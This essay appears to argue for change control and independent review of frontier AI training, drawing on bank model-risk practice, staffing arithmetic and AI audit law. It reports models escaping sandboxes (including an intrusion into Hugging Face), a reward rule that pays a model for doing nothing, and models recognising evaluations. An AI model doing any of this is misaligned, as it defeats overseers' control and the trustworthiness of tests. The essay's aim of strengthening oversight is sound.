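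Her power to pause the run has to be explicit. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically and staff were confused about whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A month earlier, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) had reported a new company rule that teams pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule evidently did not prevent the confusion in September.

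At the hypothetical developer, the checker on duty can stop the run without anyone else's approval, but the owner needs the committee's agreement to restart it. A mistaken stop wastes some hours of computing, which usually does much less harm than mistakenly continuing.

OpenAI has since adopted some of these roles. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese reporter 卜, describes the review. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The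 senior person in charge of the run answers for the safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

In the terms of the 2011 bank guidance, the dissenting report makes criticism somebody's job, and the veto gives the head of safety real influence. On paper this is stronger than the Federal Reserve's arrangement for its stress tests, where one director could use a model that the validators had rejected. But it matters who sets the dissenter's pay, and a colleague from the same team has the same reasons as everyone else on it to want the run to go ahead. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, listed the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist as having a veto, and wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have one too, so that the power did not sit at one level of management. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make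 training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside the company or outside it.

### One change to the reward code

Two weeks into the invented run, a researcher proposes changing how software repairs are scored. A typical task gives the model a faulty program that passes eight of its ten tests. The existing reward code gives one point if the repaired program passes all ten and nothing otherwise. The model rarely does this on hard tasks, so it gets little to learn from. The researcher wants to give 0.1 points for each test passed. In a two-day trial, the average score rises from 0.10 to 0.78, and the researcher describes this in the change request as much faster learning.

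The reward code is on the list, so the request goes to the checker. She first submits the faulty program unchanged, and it still passes eight tests and scores 0.80. She then looks at the results of serious attempts made before the change. About 10% repaired both faults, 30% repaired one without breaking anything, and 60% broke something else and passed only five tests.

| What the model does | Existing rule | Proposed rule | Corrected rule |
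|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the program alone | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Makes a serious attempt (average) | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The proposed rule scores the model higher for doing nothing than for trying. The average score rose in the trial partly because the scoring was more generous and partly because the model was learning to return the program unchanged. The corrected rule gives half a point for each failing test that the model fixes, and nothing if a test that used to pass now fails. It keeps the researcher's idea, since a serious attempt scores higher than it did before.

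The checker approves the corrected rule for two weeks, on condition that somebody reads 100 random attempts a day and checks whether the model has found new ways to earn points without doing the work. The release team saves a checkpoint before installing the rule, so that it can undo the training as well as the code. When the two weeks end, the training software goes back to the last fully approved rule unless the checker has renewed the exception.

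The request, the exact code, her tests and the conditions go into a log that nobody on the run can edit. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for records of its agents' actions, which would also make it harder for an agent to hide what it did. Twice a year the auditor picks 20 changes from the log, including 10 that the owner called routine, and asks for the evidence behind each.

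Developers already release models with conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that while a limited group of staff was using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A bank would call the limits compensating controls.

### Twelve reviewers or sixty

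Suppose 2% of the developer's 4,000 monthly changes are material, and an independent check of each takes three working days. That is 80 checks and 240 days of work a month. A full-time reviewer works about 20 days a month, so the developer needs about 12 reviewers. That number depends almost entirely on the share of changes that are material.

| Share of changes that count as material | Checks a month | Reviewer-days | Full-time reviewers |
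|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| 2% | 80 | 240 | 12 |
| 5% | 200 | 600 | 30 |
| 10% | 400 | 1,200 | 60 |

Even 60 reviewers for 400 researchers and engineers would be far below the RMA survey's median of one validator for every two developers. But a bank's developers change a lending model a few times a year, and many more people can check a lending model than a reinforcement learning run.

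If the developer adopts the 10% definition and hires only 12 reviewers, each check gets 0.6 days, or under five hours. Reviewers will then approve changes they have barely read, and the records will look complete. If it adopts the 0.5% definition, reviewers will have plenty of time. But if 2% of the changes can alter what the model learns, 60 of those will go unchecked every month. Neither definition would last long, because researchers would find ways around the broad one, and the narrow one would lose credibility the first time an unlisted change caused a serious fault.

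Software can do much of the sorting, as the EU's numerical thresholds do for bank models. Suppose 400 of the month's changes touch one of the five parts on the list, and 340 of these affect the reward code or graders. Each night the software scores 2,000 stored attempts with the old and new versions, and 320 of the changes leave every score the same. People check the other 20, plus the 60 changes to data, safety training and access rights, which rescoring old attempts can't assess. With 80 changes to check, the developer gets the coverage of the 10% definition for roughly the review work of the 2% one.

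The sorting can miss loopholes because the stored attempts come from an earlier version of the model, and a loophole that none of them used will not change any score. A change to the code for partial credit might look harmless until the model finds the loophole a week later. Reviewers could therefore also check a random 5% of the 320, which adds 16 checks and requires between two and three more people. The software should also compare each version with the last one a person approved, so that no one can avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones.

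### When AI writes the changes

The figure of 4,000 changes a month is modest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at a software company over 28 months, or about 7,000 a month. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which a colleague can review before it joins the shared version. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. They reached the target after ten months, and by then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

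Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not revert or fix more merged changes than before, which could mean that human review had not been catching much, or that the AI reviewers did the job just as well. But the number of reverted changes is a poor measure for reward code, because the partial-credit rule in the example would have run without an error message, and the researchers were pleased with its results.

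AI developers use these tools heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The number of changes may have grown less. But if the invented developer's 4,000 changes became 8,000, it would need 24 reviewers instead of 12 under the same definition of a material change.

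AI-written changes may also take longer to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites research finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Volunteers run many of those projects, so this finding is weak evidence about review inside an AI company.

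A researcher who asked an AI model to write the scoring code may not know why a particular line is there, so the checker has to test the code as a bank tests a vendor's model, by feeding it inputs and checking the output. The checker can ask an AI model to help, but the model that wrote the code may miss its own mistakes.

### Harms too rare to back-test

The lending bank learned of its mistake from 2,600 defaults, but the most serious harms from an AI model are too rare for anyone to estimate their rate the way a bank estimates a default rate. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

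Suppose the finished model would do something seriously harmful in one task out of a million. A checker who tries 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no such harm. She would need about 3 million tasks with no such harm to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, and a person or program would have to check each record for it. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a month, it would cause about ten such harms a month.

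Developers have found a partial substitute in replaying past incidents against new controls. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that OpenAI had replayed the Hugging Face activity with its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also replayed a small set of cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

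These replays are useful, but a bank would not accept them as back-tests, because OpenAI's engineers knew about the incidents when they designed the safeguards. The September escape is better evidence because it was new. Business Today reported that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. The monitoring worked that time, and the delay was in deciding to stop.

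AI models also differ from bank models in that they can notice a test. A formula for loan defaults gives the same answer whether or not a validator is watching. In OpenAI's research on what it calls metagaming, models reasoned at length about how a test would score them. By the end of one kind of training, the researchers had trouble telling whether a model thought it was being evaluated. A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model behaved well because it expected a grade. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore call for tracking how often models recognise tests and setting limits beyond which a run cannot proceed.

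A related weakness is that the example's list of material changes assumes the developer can tell in advance which parts of the run matter. OpenAI expected its flattering ChatGPT update to be fairly subtle. Anthropic's leak of reasoning into reward code came from a technical error, so no researcher would have declared it as a change.

### Finding people who can check

Bank validators and quants have similar skills, and a bank that lacks validators can hire consultants. Few people understand a frontier training run, and many of them are on the team that runs it or work for a competitor. The hypothetical developer could move researchers into the assurance group for a year at a time, with the same pay. They would have up-to-date knowledge, but they would expect to return to the people whose work they had criticised. A longer posting, or a promise that the lead researcher will have no say in their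 next appraisal, would reduce the pressure to go easy on those people.

The checkers would also lack an agreed standard. A bank validator who finds 2,600 defaults where the model predicted 2,000 can point to a formula that any quant accepts. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latest models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that there was no settled science for developing AI safely and that the companies were improvising. A checker who believes a change will make the model deceptive may have only her judgement to offer, and the lead researcher can counter with his own. ChatGPT's testers were in that position in April 2025 when they said the new version felt slightly off.

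Safety cases are one attempt to give these arguments a common form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They give the checker specific claims to challenge. For the invented run, one claim might be that the reward code cannot access the model's reasoning, which she can test in a day. A claim that the model does not want to escape its sandbox is much harder to test, and putting it in a structured document does not make it easier. thezvi thought OpenAI's guidelines were far better than current practice but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

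### Auditors in place of examiners

No US agency examines AI developers the way the OCC examines national banks. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House staff member, argued in June 2026 that the federal government had in effect begun to decide which of the strongest models could be released to the public, without knowing what standard the models had to meet. The essay blamed this partly on a lack of technical staff. Officials had hired an industry expert to run the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and fired him within days. The OCC's examiners had a detailed handbook.

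State law will require outside audits of AI developers before it provides for government examiners. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for complying. Auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

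The Illinois law also requires an anonymous channel for staff concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted that the person who reports a concern must get monthly updates, and officers and directors must get a quarterly summary. At AXA Rosenberg, staff could have used such a channel to report the coding error without going through the founder who wanted it kept quiet.

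An Illinois auditor may still check little of a training run. The law is largely about each developer's own published safety framework, so what the auditor checks depends heavily on what the developer puts in it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for the California and EU laws, covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's equivalent framework doesn't commit the company to anything on internal use. If the frameworks for Illinois have the same scope, an auditor could give the invented developer a clean report without looking at its reward code.

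The audits may also never happen. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* reported on a leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. The bill would bar states from requiring independent evaluations. But in September, The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that OpenAI had asked Congress for independent assessments, and that California had passed two laws setting up a framework for third-party evaluation and audits.

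Developers could appoint internal auditors without waiting for any of this. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed that these auditors report to the board, as they do in the banks' third line of defence. He conceded that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise a bad practice. Capture seems the most serious of these problems for an AI developer. AXA Rosenberg had an internal audit programme, but it did not cover the research centre where the error occurred.

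OpenAI has meanwhile let outsiders in. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations for what it calls embedded evaluations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, described the terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
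| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training data, checkpoints and records of interventions in training. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. This is much better access than a bank usually gets to a vendor's model.

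The critics mainly objected that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees, while these pilots are short, exclude the company's internal chat and limit whom the evaluators can talk to. Another of thezvi's objections, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, matters more for change control. They will examine models, as validators do, but none has the auditor's job of checking whether every run had an approved safety case or whether the dissenting reports changed anything. OpenAI could fill that gap with one more contract or with the internal audit department that Schuett proposed.

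Outside checkers also depend on the company that lets them in. The consultant the SEC imposed on AXA Rosenberg could take no other work from the firm for two years afterwards. thezvi cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which reflects well on Goodfire but shows how close such relationships can get. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argued in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that overseers need funding the company cannot withdraw and the power to make decisions that bind it. They sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, so they have a stake in that approach. Their board would be too slow to review 80 changes a month, but a similar body could decide which changes are listed as material, and the developer should not be able to shorten that list during a run.

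### Delay and empty procedure

Researchers have good reasons to worry about delay. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's stricter rules for research environments had caused significant costs and delays, and that a significant number of jobs were still on hold in August. It also reported that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model output being monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new requirements, which include a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, slow its releases.

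Much of that cost came from rebuilding sandboxes and monitoring. Reviewing changes should cost less, because the invented run continues under the old reward code while the checker looks at the new code. A three-day check delays an improvement by three days in an eight-week run. Delays become serious when requests queue. If the developer has ten reviewers but enough work for twelve, the backlog grows by 40 reviewer-days a month. After six months, a new request waits more than a month for review, by which time the run is over, and researchers would be right to call the process useless to them.

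Competition makes these delays harder to accept. Toner described the companies as in a race in which each says it wants to act responsibly until a rival gets close. If only one developer checks its changes, it may fear losing a few weeks to a rival that does not. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. Agreeing on a common list of material changes would be a suitable first task for it. The companies would be writing rules for themselves, so outsiders would need a say in them.

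Other critics worry that the checks will turn into paperwork. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay on 3 October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as wanting people to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, to the companies' culture. thezvi answered that developers need rules and laws too, but thought them hopeless without a strong safety culture, because people determined to game a rule can do so. The bank cases support both points. JPMorgan's staff worked around its rules, but the SEC could order AXA Rosenberg to change its procedures and could hardly have ordered it to improve its culture.

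According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, Robinson also wanted AI developers to copy nuclear plants and busy airports, where redundant systems stop one person's error from becoming a disaster. The invented developer has some redundancy, since the software, the checker and the release team would all have to fail before a bad reward rule reached the run. But all three work from the same list of material changes, so a dangerous kind of change that nobody thought to list would get past them all. The auditor's sample of routine changes is the only control that does not rely on the list, and it covers 20 of about 48,000 changes a year.
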